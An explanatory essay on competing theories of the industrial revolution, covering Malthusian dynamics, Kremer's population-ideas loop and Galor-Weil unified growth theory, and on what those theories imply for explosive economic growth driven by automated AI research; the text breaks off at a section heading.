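# What competing theories of the industrial revolution imply for AI-driven explosive growth

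## What was the industrial revolution, and what would an AI-driven repeat look like?

The industrial revolution was the change, centred on Britain between about 1750 and 1850, in which spinning machines, coal-smelted iron, steam engines and factories spread through the economy and output began to grow steadily faster than population. For thousands of years before it, living standards had risen slowly or not at all. Afterwards they kept rising, first in Britain, then in the rest of western Europe and its overseas offshoots, and in most other regions only after about 1950. Economists and historians disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to forces at work throughout history, such as population growth and the ideas that larger populations produce. Others attribute it to conditions specific to Britain, such as its wages, coal, institutions or scientific culture, or to luck.

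The old dispute now bears on forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems have begun to do research, which until recently only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth, since each gain adds automated researchers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argued that AI systems that do research could restart a loop that had sped up growth for most of history, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output leads to more researchers, and more researchers lead to more ideas.

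### How fast economies grew

Average income worldwide rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Growth during the revolution itself was much slower than that total suggests. The table combines the economic historian Crafts's estimates for Britain, from *Industrialization* (2014), with the economist Angus Maddison's long-run series, from *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). Output is gross domestic product adjusted for inflation. The rates for 1500–1700 and 1913–2001 are calculated from Maddison's totals.

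| Place | Period | Output, % a year | Output per person, % a year | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1500–1700 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Maddison |
| Britain | 1760–1800 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Crafts |
| Britain | 1800–1830 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Crafts |
| Britain | 1830–1860 | 2.3 | 0.9 | Crafts |
| United Kingdom | 1913–2001 | 1.9 | 1.6 | Maddison |
| World | 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Maddison |
| World | 1500–1820 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Maddison |
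| World | 1820–1870 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Maddison |
| World | 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.3 | Maddison |
| World | 1913–2001 | 3.0 | 1.6 | Maddison |

Until 1830 most of Britain's extra output went to feeding and clothing extra people, and steam power added almost nothing to productivity. Crafts therefore rejects the older picture of a sudden "take-off", which the economist W. W. Rostow made popular in 1960. Crafts finds it remarkable that income per person rose at all. He judges that in the early eighteenth century, population growth above about 0.5% a year pushed British wages down. After 1830 the population grew by 1.4% a year and incomes still rose.

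Incomes in the rest of the world hardly grew at first. Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the database that Maddison began, estimate that world income per person rose by only 4% in total between 1820 and 1850, while Britain's rose by 31%. Their figures imply that from 1900 to 2016 income per person grew by about 1.6% a year for the world and 1.4% for Britain. They also imply about 1.6% for the United States, which economists usually take as the frontier of technology and income, though Davidson puts growth at the frontier since 1900 at about 2%. Total world output has grown by slightly more than 3% a year since 1900, according to the website HumanProgress.

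The early figures are much less reliable than the late ones. Historians reconstruct them from manor records, tithe payments, builders' wages and the size of towns, and Maddison warned that conjecture plays a bigger part before 1820. He estimated income per person in the United Kingdom in 1500 at 714 dollars in 1990 prices. A later estimate for England, which Crafts reproduces, is 1,114 dollars at the same prices. The two estimates cover different territories, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Even for 1820, Bolt and van Zanden give three of the world's eight regions the third of their four grades for data quality and the other five the lowest. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines three datasets into one series reaching 2025, and rounds everything before 1990 because of the uncertainty. We can safely say that growth rose roughly tenfold between the early modern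 period and the twentieth century, but it is disputed whether it rose smoothly or in steps.

### The basic concepts

Most economies before the industrial revolution were Malthusian, after the English writer Thomas Malthus: higher output led to more people, so income per person returned to a low level. A village with a set area of fields shows how. Suppose its output is

Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

where Z is land, L is the number of workers, A is the quality of their techniques and α is the weight of land in production. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from this equation in their study of England from 1250 to 1870. Output per worker is A · (Z/L)^α, which falls as more workers crowd onto the same land. Let α be one half, purely for illustration. If the villagers discover a crop rotation that raises A by 41%, each of them is at first 41% better off. More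 of their children survive and the population grows. Once it has doubled, output per worker is back where it began, because 1.41 × √½ is almost exactly 1. The village has twice the people and the same poverty.

England went through something close to this in reverse. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. Bouscasse and colleagues find that by 1630 England was back at almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. But they estimate that the population took more than a century to recover half of a loss, so wages could stay well above their old level for generations.

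Land in the village is a fixed factor, an input that no amount of spending can increase. An accumulable input grows when output is spent on it. Machines are the standard example, since a farmer can sell part of the harvest and buy a second plough. In a Malthusian economy workers are accumulable too, because extra food makes the population grow. The distinction matters because increasing one input while another stays fixed brings diminishing returns. For example, a tenth plough adds little to a farm with two ploughmen.

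Ideas don't have this problem because they are non-rival, meaning that everyone can use them at once. Davidson gives the example of a solar panel design, which many factories can use at the same time, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one place. Doubling the number of factories and workers therefore doubles output without anyone having to invent the designs again. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why models built on ideas can produce accelerating growth.

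Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a mill takes on 6% more workers, machinery and land and produces 10% more cloth, its total factor productivity has risen by about 4%. Crafts estimates that British productivity grew 0.4% a year between 1760 and 1830 and 0.7% a year between 1830 and 1860. Using a different method, Bouscasse and colleagues find lower rates of about 0.2% a year from 1600 to 1800 and 0.5% a year from 1810 to 1860, after more than three centuries of no growth. They estimate that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, while a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark has it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Productivity is hard to measure partly because it is a residual, the growth that remains after accounting for measured inputs. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute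 much of the faster output growth of the industrial revolution to the shrinking importance of land, and had they ignored that change, they would have found a much larger jump in productivity around 1810.

The last historical concept is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates from the late nineteenth century, after which rising incomes no longer led people to have more children. In Maddison's figures, the United Kingdom's population grew by 0.87% a year between 1870 and 1913 but by only 0.22% between 1973 and 2001, when income per person was several times higher. In a Malthusian economy, the higher income would have sped up population growth. Davidson dates the break to about 1880 and argues that it explains why growth at the frontier has stayed near 2% a year since 1900 instead of continuing to accelerate. On this account, extra output no longer led to more people, and so no longer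 led to more researchers by that route.

### What would count as a repeat

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 0.32% a year, the growth rate from 1500 to 1820, output doubles in about 217 years. At 3% it doubles in 23 years, and at 30% in 2.6 years. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply world output almost fourteenfold, about as much as average income rose in the two centuries after 1820.

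A growth mode is a long period with its own typical growth rate, and a growth-mode shift is a lasting move to a much higher rate. Farming economies grew by something like 0.1% to 0.3% a year and the industrial world economy has grown by about 3%, so the last shift was a tenfold rise. Explosive growth would be another tenfold rise, but it would probably happen much faster. In the data Davidson uses, the last rise took about 500 years, with world growth first passing 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

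People often use "a new industrial revolution" to mean much less than 30% annual growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares growth in world income per person before and after two later waves of technology. Growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the wave of 1870–1914, and to 2.50% with the digital technology that followed 1970. Another doubling would raise growth to about 5% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but still far below 30%.

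Growth scenarios differ in how long the faster growth lasts as well as in its size. A level effect is a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, after which growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07% a year. People are then permanently about 7% richer than they would have been. In another scenario, growth climbs from about 2% to 18% a year and stays there from 2045. That would be a growth-mode shift even though it falls short of the 30% threshold. The paper's scenarios range from an extra 0.12% a year, which follows the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect, to the 30% a year and beyond that the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade.

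### Three questions about the past

Using the industrial revolution to forecast growth requires separating three questions: why growth rose at all, why it rose when it did, and why it rose in Britain. Crafts finds the third reasonably easy to answer. By the eighteenth century Britain had secure property rights, a strong but constrained state, high incomes, coal, water power and skilled textile workers, so it was well placed to exploit any new technology. But none of these advantages changed much just before the revolution, so they don't explain its timing.

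Unified growth models are mainly meant to explain why growth rose at all. Oded Galor, the economist who coined the name, reserves it in *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2024) for models in which technology, population and income evolve together, so that long stagnation, the escape from it and modern growth all arise within one system without an outside shock. In his version, larger populations produced more inventors and more demand for inventions, and better technology supported larger populations. For millennia the gains went into population growth while living standards stayed flat. Eventually technology advanced fast enough to make education worth paying for, parents had fewer children and schooled them more, and income per person took off. Models that fit the label more loosely cover only part of this history, or take the path of technology or population as given.

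On contingent accounts, industrialisation would have come later, elsewhere or not at all without conditions particular to one place. In Crafts's summary, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain invented the new machines because high wages, cheap capital and very cheap energy made them profitable there. Joel Mokyr, also an economic historian, mainly credits the Enlightenment, which he thinks directed science towards practical problems and improved the incentives for enterprise. Crafts regards the two explanations as competing but compatible, and would like to see more evidence for both.

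A theory can answer one of these questions well without answering the others. Allen tries to explain why the industrial revolution happened in Britain, but his argument does little to explain its date. On Crafts's figures, English wages were already high enough in 1650 to make it profitable to use the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine for spinning several threads at once, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model that treats the world as a single economy to output since 10,000 BC. It can generate accelerating growth, but because it contains no countries, it can't explain why growth took off in Britain rather than China. Galor also tries to explain differences between countries, which he traces to deep-rooted historical factors that sped up or delayed the same process. If a key invention has a small chance of occurring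 each year, as Crafts suggests, then a breakthrough becomes likely over the centuries, but its date and perhaps its location remain unpredictable.

Crafts draws no lesson for AI, but his distinction suggests that a forecast of AI-driven growth depends mostly on why growth rose at all. Only a general mechanism, such as the loop between ideas and people, could operate again with different inputs. An explanation of Britain's lead is more useful as a list of conditions to check, such as whether today's prices reward the inventions that would matter and whether institutions let people use them.

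## If more people meant more ideas, would AI researchers make growth accelerate again?

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) contains the best-known mathematical model of the loop between ideas and people. It models world population since one million BC from two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that technology limits how many people can live. The second is that more people invent more technology. Ideas are non-rival, so everyone can learn from every inventor, and twice as many people means twice as many potential inventors.

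### Kremer's model

Treat the whole world as the Malthusian village of the last section, with its land set equal to 1. In the same notation (A for technology, α for the weight of land), output is

Y = A · L^(1−α)

and income per person is A / L^α. As in the village, changes in population pull income back to some low level ȳ. If that happens quickly, the population that the world can support is

L = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

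Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Kremer then supposes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Writing γ for research productivity per person, the growth rate of technology is γ · L. Put the two results together and

growth rate of population = (γ/α) · L

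So the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. At the rate Kremer estimated from historical data, going from one billion people to two takes about 95 years, from two to four about 48, and from four to eight about 24. Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted such a curve and put the date at Friday 13 November 2026, presumably in jest, as Kremer remarks.

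The rival hypothesis is that technology improves at its own pace, regardless of how many people there are. Population growth would then be unrelated to population size.

### Tests on world population

Kremer compared population growth with population size over 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. For 1700, when the world had 610 million people, the line gives 0.32% a year, and actual growth over the next half-century was 0.33%. For 1900, the line gives 0.85% and actual growth was 0.83%. Population series from three other historians gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Growth was accelerating long before steam power. On Kremer's figures, population grew less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from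 then to the year 1, and 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

The ancient population figures are mostly inferred from archaeology, and Kremer concedes large proportional errors. But he argues that growth was so close to zero then that even a large proportional error in it is tiny in absolute terms, and that random errors would tend to hide the relationship. Systematic error is a harder problem, because whoever filled the gaps in the record had some theory of population in mind. Kremer says that his main source, the *Atlas of World Population History* by McEvedy and Jones, seems to rest on a different theory from his, in which population levels off between major inventions.

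The fit is also weaker in places. The relationship loses statistical significance around the Black Death and the Mongol conquests without an adjustment for the uneven length of the periods. Kremer finds a break in 1800 if he stops the data in 1960, which he thinks could reflect a jump in research productivity. Davidson considers the ancient data too uncertain to tell a smooth acceleration from a slow step, and notes that Roodman's similar model, fitted to world output, predicted slower growth around the industrial revolution than actually occurred.

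A rival to Kremer's hypothesis is that technology accelerated its own growth and population followed. Kremer shows that such a model can match the long-run record only if each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold. I think this is his best argument against the rival hypothesis, although it assumes that one equation covers both the Stone Age and the 1980s.

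### Tests on isolated regions

Kremer's second test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it needs no population series. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The table shows where each region stood in about 1500, beside the densities the model gives once Kremer sets its one free parameter to match the Old World.

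| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians had no boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. A random ranking would match the order by size one time in 24 for four regions and one time in 120 for five.

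The model predicts the order of the regions better than their densities. It gives the Americas about a sixth of their actual density, and it matches the Old World only if research productivity is about six times what Kremer's population data imply. Davidson offers another explanation for the order, which is that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Larger regions have more of most things, including people, species and climates, so five cases cannot separate the effect of population from the effect of resources.

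A more familiar objection is that China and India had the most people but did not industrialise first. Kremer answers that ideas spread between countries. Belgium is rich because it can use what others invent, so the model applies to the world as a whole and not to each country. He also allows research productivity to depend on income and institutions, which can make a populous poor country less inventive than a small rich one.

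Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the model. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) used natural differences in land between countries and found that, before industrialisation, better technology led to larger populations but not significantly richer ones.

### Why the loop broke

In the simple model, population adjusts to technology instantly, so growth accelerates for ever. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to hold income down, but it does so only if income is a little higher, so income creeps up. Eventually technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, even at its highest rate, and income climbs quickly.

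Richer parents then have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations, including the rising value of parents' time, especially women's, and more spending on education. According to *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), world population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year, when there were some three billion people, and then declined.

Fewer births explain why population stopped accelerating, but Kremer's simple research equation still implies that a larger population should have faster growth in ideas. That did not happen. As *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, the economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen much faster than population over the century while economic growth had not risen at all. Jones's answer was semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs ever more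 researchers:

growth rate of ideas = c · R^λ / A^φ

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For ideas to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of ideas = (λ/φ) · growth rate of research effort

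The ratio λ/φ is the return to research, written r below. If a constant share of people do research, research effort grows as fast as population, so idea growth equals population growth times r. If r is 0.3, population growth of 1% a year sustains idea growth of 0.3% a year, and a constant population sustains no idea growth.

Davidson gives about a 75% probability that population growth was the ultimate source of the past century's steady economic growth. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, this theory implies slower economic growth for the rest of this century unless something replaces the missing researchers. In a competing theory from the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research more thinly as the economy expands, which keeps economic growth steady even without population growth. Davidson doubts this theory, partly because it implies that the number of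 firms grows faster than the population.

### AI workers as labour that output can buy

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could repair the broken link. If robots could do anything a human worker can for less money, total labour would be human labour plus AI labour. The economy could then accumulate labour again by building more robots, and the loop could restart with AI systems in place of people. Davidson gave this scenario more than a one-in-three chance of producing explosive growth, and put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%.

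In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the argument conditional on AI that can do most or all tasks in the economy. Given such AI, they judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They argued that electricity and computers did not speed up growth because labour remained the one major input that could not be increased by reinvesting output. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu put labour's share of world output at 65–70%.

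### The condition for acceleration

Let X stand for everything that output can buy, meaning machines, buildings and AI workers. Let d be the returns to X, so that doubling X multiplies output by 2^d:

Y = A · X^d

Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on X and another on research. If output grows steadily at a rate g, then X and research effort grow at g too. By Jones's result, ideas grow at r · g. Output growth is the growth of ideas plus d times the growth of X, which comes to

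r · g + d · g = (r + d) · g

If r + d equals 1, any growth rate sustains itself. If the sum is above 1, each round of spending yields more growth than the one before, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, each round yields less and growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu also prove, without assuming steady growth, that the growth rate rises with the level of output when r + d is above 1.

If r is 0.3, the threshold for d is 0.7. If a perfect copy of every factory, machine and AI worker would double output, d is 1 and r + d is 1.3. Growth of 10% in inputs and research then leads to 13% growth in output, followed by 17% and 22% in the next rounds. If d is 0.6, growth instead falls from 10% to 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%, and the boost dies away. Each round takes time, because factories have to be built and research has to produce results.

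The table applies the same calculation to earlier economies, with r = 0.3 throughout. That is a strong assumption for farming economies because the estimate comes from the modern United States.

| Economy | What output can buy | d | r + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land's weight one third | people | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Farming, land's weight one tenth | people and tools | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Industrial, since the demographic transition | machines | 0.3 | 0.6 |
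| Full automation | machines and AI workers | up to 1 | up to 1.3 |

Davidson considers a rival explanation, that growth stopped accelerating because returns to research fell sharply. In the industrial row, with machines alone, r would have to exceed 0.7 for growth to accelerate. The fall in births was therefore enough to stop the acceleration even if returns to research had been twice as high.

The farming rows fit the theory less well. Growth did accelerate, so either land had a fairly small weight or the return to research, r, was once above 0.3. Kremer's own rough calculation gives an r of about 2, because he divided productivity growth of 2% a year by population growth of 1%. The estimate near 0.3 instead divides productivity growth by the growth of research effort, which grew much faster than population. Research effort is the better measure for AI, since AI workers would add to it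 directly.

Full automation is a strong assumption. Suppose r is 0.3 and labour has a weight of 0.7 in production. If AI takes over half of labour's weight, d is 0.65 and growth still fades. For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over more than about 57%, and that threshold is lower only if the returns to research are higher. These figures treat the weights as fixed, but where human tasks are bottlenecks, their weight rises as everything else gets cheaper, which makes the condition harder to meet.

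Limits on land and energy could also hold d down. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth (a 10% to 33% chance), because people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land and use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Passing the threshold does not determine how fast output grows. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated growth with no new ideas and d equal to 1, where the rate depends on the cost of an AI worker. With a savings rate of 20%, output grows by about 30% a year if a worker costs 15,000 dollars, and by about 6% if a worker costs 150,000 dollars, which corresponds to a higher estimate of the human brain's computing power. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude from a review of growth models that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

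### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

The figure of 0.3 comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who in 2020 estimated r at about 0.32 for the American economy. Erdil and Besiroglu use that estimate to set their threshold for d at 0.68. The evidence shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but the condition already allows for that. A lower r raises the threshold, so with r at 0.1, growth would still accelerate if d were above 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that the difficulty of research prevents explosive growth at less than 10%.

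*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the growing difficulty of finding ideas with the supply of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, so an AI workforce could grow 18-fold in little more than a year. But some of that growth comes from spending more on hardware, so an 18-fold increase at the same cost would take longer.

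Since 2023 attention has moved from the whole economy to AI research, because AI companies have begun to automate their own work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A feedback loop inside AI research could start long before robots can do every job, but the threshold for accelerating growth is higher. If the stock of chips is fixed, only better software can add AI researchers. Research effort then grows as fast as software improves, so growth accelerates only if r alone exceeds 1.

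Besiroglu's team estimated r for software from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record every proposed change and test it in games against the current version. They compared the number of tests with the computing power that successful changes saved, and got slightly less than 1, which is well above 0.32 and just short of what a software-only loop needs. Chess engines may be a poor guide to AI models, though. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a software-only loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The chance rises to about 65% for a loop that works through better chip designs and about 80% for one that works through making more chips.

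*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several sectors that improve one another. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years.

### How many researchers can work at once?

All these estimates come from periods when research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Kremer's data include no population growth above about 2% a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) projects that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated research workforce 100-fold. Nobody has observed how research output responds to so many extra workers.

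Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard equation must fail at some point, because it implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. A factory that makes robots can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round begins. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since part of a training run must wait for earlier parts to finish. A million AI researchers would also need distinct plans and a way to combine their results.

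Trammell therefore adds a second input, the technology for dividing up and coordinating research, such as software that runs teams of AI agents. The scarcer input limits progress. If coordination improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

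Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge. They could also become more capable without growing in number. But researchers have barely studied how quickly coordination improves. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

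### Does AI do every research task?

The condition r + d > 1 assumes that output alone can buy research effort. If people keep half the weight in research and their number does not grow, research effort grows half as fast as output. An r of 0.3 then has the effect of an r of 0.15, so d must exceed 0.85 instead of 0.7.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines what happens as the human share of research tasks shrinks. Growth slows if AI takes over the remaining tasks too slowly, because people become the limiting factor. Automating more tasks is not enough by itself, because more capable AI raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but only cheaper AI adds researchers. A fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find.

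Interviews with AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest which tasks might remain for humans. Both optimists and sceptics often expected choosing good ideas to be harder to automate than running experiments. One participant reasoned that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. These are opinions, and automation has moved quickly since the interviews.

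*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates how much more research each new AI model must yield for progress to sustain its own acceleration, assuming that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. By its estimates, Anthropic would have met this condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%. Speeding up human tasks by 15% would not be enough, because labour accounts for only part of research. The paper stresses that its inputs are highly uncertain and that research has probably become more responsive to better AI, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

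## If demand for education ended stagnation, what follows when AI supplies the skills?

Kremer assumed the fall in births that broke his loop rather than deriving it. In his model, population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, explained the fall in births by the demand for schooling. They extended Kremer's loop by letting parents choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give each one. Their model, published in final form in 2000, is the core of the unified growth theory that Galor has developed since.

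### The choice between more children and more schooling

Each parent in the model divides a fixed amount of time between work and children. Every child has one parent, so one child each keeps the population constant. A child takes up a share a of the parent's time, plus b for each unit of schooling e. Parents who earn comfortably more than subsistence devote a fixed share s of their time to children, which gives

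number of children per parent = s / (a + b · e)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each parent spends 15% of their time on children and an unschooled child takes 10%. Each parent then has 1.5 children, and the population grows by half every generation. If schooling takes another 5% per child, each parent has one child and the population stops growing.

These parents choose schooling according to how fast technology is changing, not how much they earn. Higher wages let them afford more children but also raise the earnings they give up to care for each child, and the two effects cancel. Galor and Weil took the link between schooling and technological change from the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued in 1964 that where farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods change, the parents' know-how loses value and the ability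 to judge new methods becomes more valuable. In the model, parents buy no schooling until the speed of technological change passes a threshold, and above it they buy more as change gets faster.

The very poor behave differently. They have to work a minimum amount to feed themselves, so higher pay frees some of their time, which they spend on having more children. This is the Malthusian part of the model.

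The remaining link runs from people back to technology:

growth rate of technology = f(e, L)

L is the population, and f rises with both schooling and population, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Technology improves a little even when nobody goes to school.

### Why the escape needs no outside shock

Suppose parents start paying for schooling once technology improves by more than 10% a generation. A small unschooled population might manage 2%, so nobody goes to school and the next generation manages about 2% as well. But better technology feeds more people, and a larger population improves technology faster. Over many centuries the rate creeps up to 5% and then 9%, still too low for parents to pay for schooling. At 11%, some parents begin to pay. Their children improve technology by perhaps 14%, which makes schooling worth still more. Schooling and technological progress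 keep raising each other until extra schooling adds too little for this to continue.

Just before the threshold, the economy has two stable states. At 9%, a society that already had schools could keep them, because schooled people might improve technology by 20%. An unschooled society stays unschooled, since no parent has a reason to be the first to educate their children. A large enough shock could move it to the schooled state, but Galor and Weil's model does not require one, because population growth eventually removes the unschooled state. Galor compares this to a kettle, in which the water looks calm until it boils. He rejects a single great shock as the explanation because British productivity rose gradually.

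The economy passes through three regimes on the way. The last column shows how much of Europe's output growth went into population growth, based on Maddison's figures.

| Regime | Technology | Schooling | Effect of higher income on births | Income per person | Share of output growth matched by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | slow | none | more births | flat | all (500–1500) |
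| Post-Malthusian | faster | a little | more births | rises slowly | two-thirds (1700–1820) |
| Modern growth | fast | high | none | rises steadily | a fifth (1929–1990) |

In the middle regime, technological change raises births by making parents richer and lowers them by making schooling more valuable. The first effect is stronger until most parents have incomes above subsistence. The equations capture this stage less well than the verbal account does, because they keep income per person at subsistence throughout. Galor and Weil attribute this to the simplifying assumption that parents teach their own children, so schooling never counts as output.

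### Did schooling come early enough?

Schooling in England and Wales rose before fertility fell, as the theory requires, but it rose late. Galor and Weil report that people born between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of school. The average was 5.2 years for those born between 1852 and 1856, and 9.1 for those born between 1897 and 1906. Fertility peaked in 1871, and births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 29% between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century.

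By Crafts's estimates, productivity growth had already picked up between 1830 and 1860, before the children of the 1850s started work. Basic literacy had risen little by 1840. The historian Roger Schofield found from marriage registers that about 60% of English bridegrooms could sign their names in the 1750s and about two-thirds in 1840. So mass education can't have produced the first machines, but the theory doesn't require that, because in it population starts the acceleration and schooling responds. On this evidence, schooling could help explain why growth lasted after 1850, unlike earlier spurts, but it explains little about the preceding century.

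Average education levels may also hide the influence of a small, highly educated group. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment, to measure how many highly educated people each French city had. Cities with more subscribers grew faster once industrialisation began, while cities with higher literacy did not. Galor counts this work, along with studies of steam engines in England and of schooling in Germany, as evidence that early industry needed skill. I think it fits his theory only in part, because if a small elite supplied the skill, growth could have taken off without any change in how ordinary families raised their children.

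Two separate links in the chain have better support. The economists Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the new crop varieties of the green revolution raised the return to schooling in India and that enrolment rose with it, much as Schultz would have expected. Galor lists studies from the United States, Germany, France, Ireland, China, England and Nigeria in which families with fewer children gave each child more education.

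It is harder to show that the demand for skill was the main reason births fell. Life expectancy also rose, child labour declined and women's wages caught up with men's, and Galor treats all three as reinforcing causes. The timing is awkward for the skill explanation too. Births in France began to fall in the mid-eighteenth century, nearly a century before the rest of western Europe, and Galor attributes that early fall to culture and only the steep decline after 1870 to economic forces. Fertility peaked in Germany in 1875, only four years after England and Wales, although Britain had industrialised decades earlier.

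### Did selection favour families who invested in their children?

Other versions of the theory replace population size with a slow change in the population's makeup. In a 2002 model by Galor and Omer Moav, some parents care slightly more than others about how well their children do. Before industrialisation, their children are better prepared and earn more, and higher earners have more surviving children, so the trait spreads. Once it is common enough, technology speeds up and growth takes off, whatever the size of the population.

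The best evidence comes from genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of the European settlers of Quebec, covering 1608 to 1800. Founders with moderately sized families had more descendants after four generations than founders with very large ones, because their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. A similar pattern holds for English families between 1541 and 1851. But Quebec was a small population with abundant land, and Galor extends the result to early human history by analogy. Researchers also can't use these records to distinguish an inherited trait from wealth or habits that parents passed on.

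Clark made a related argument about England in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He estimated from wills that the richest men left about twice as many children as the poorest, and he concluded that the habits of the prosperous, such as patience and hard work, had spread down through society. The economist Samuel Bowles objected that children resemble their parents too weakly in such traits, so an advantage would mostly vanish within a few generations. The selection theories trace growth to a slow change in human families, and training a new AI model involves no such change, so they seem to imply little about AI.

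### Modern growth is steady only if population is

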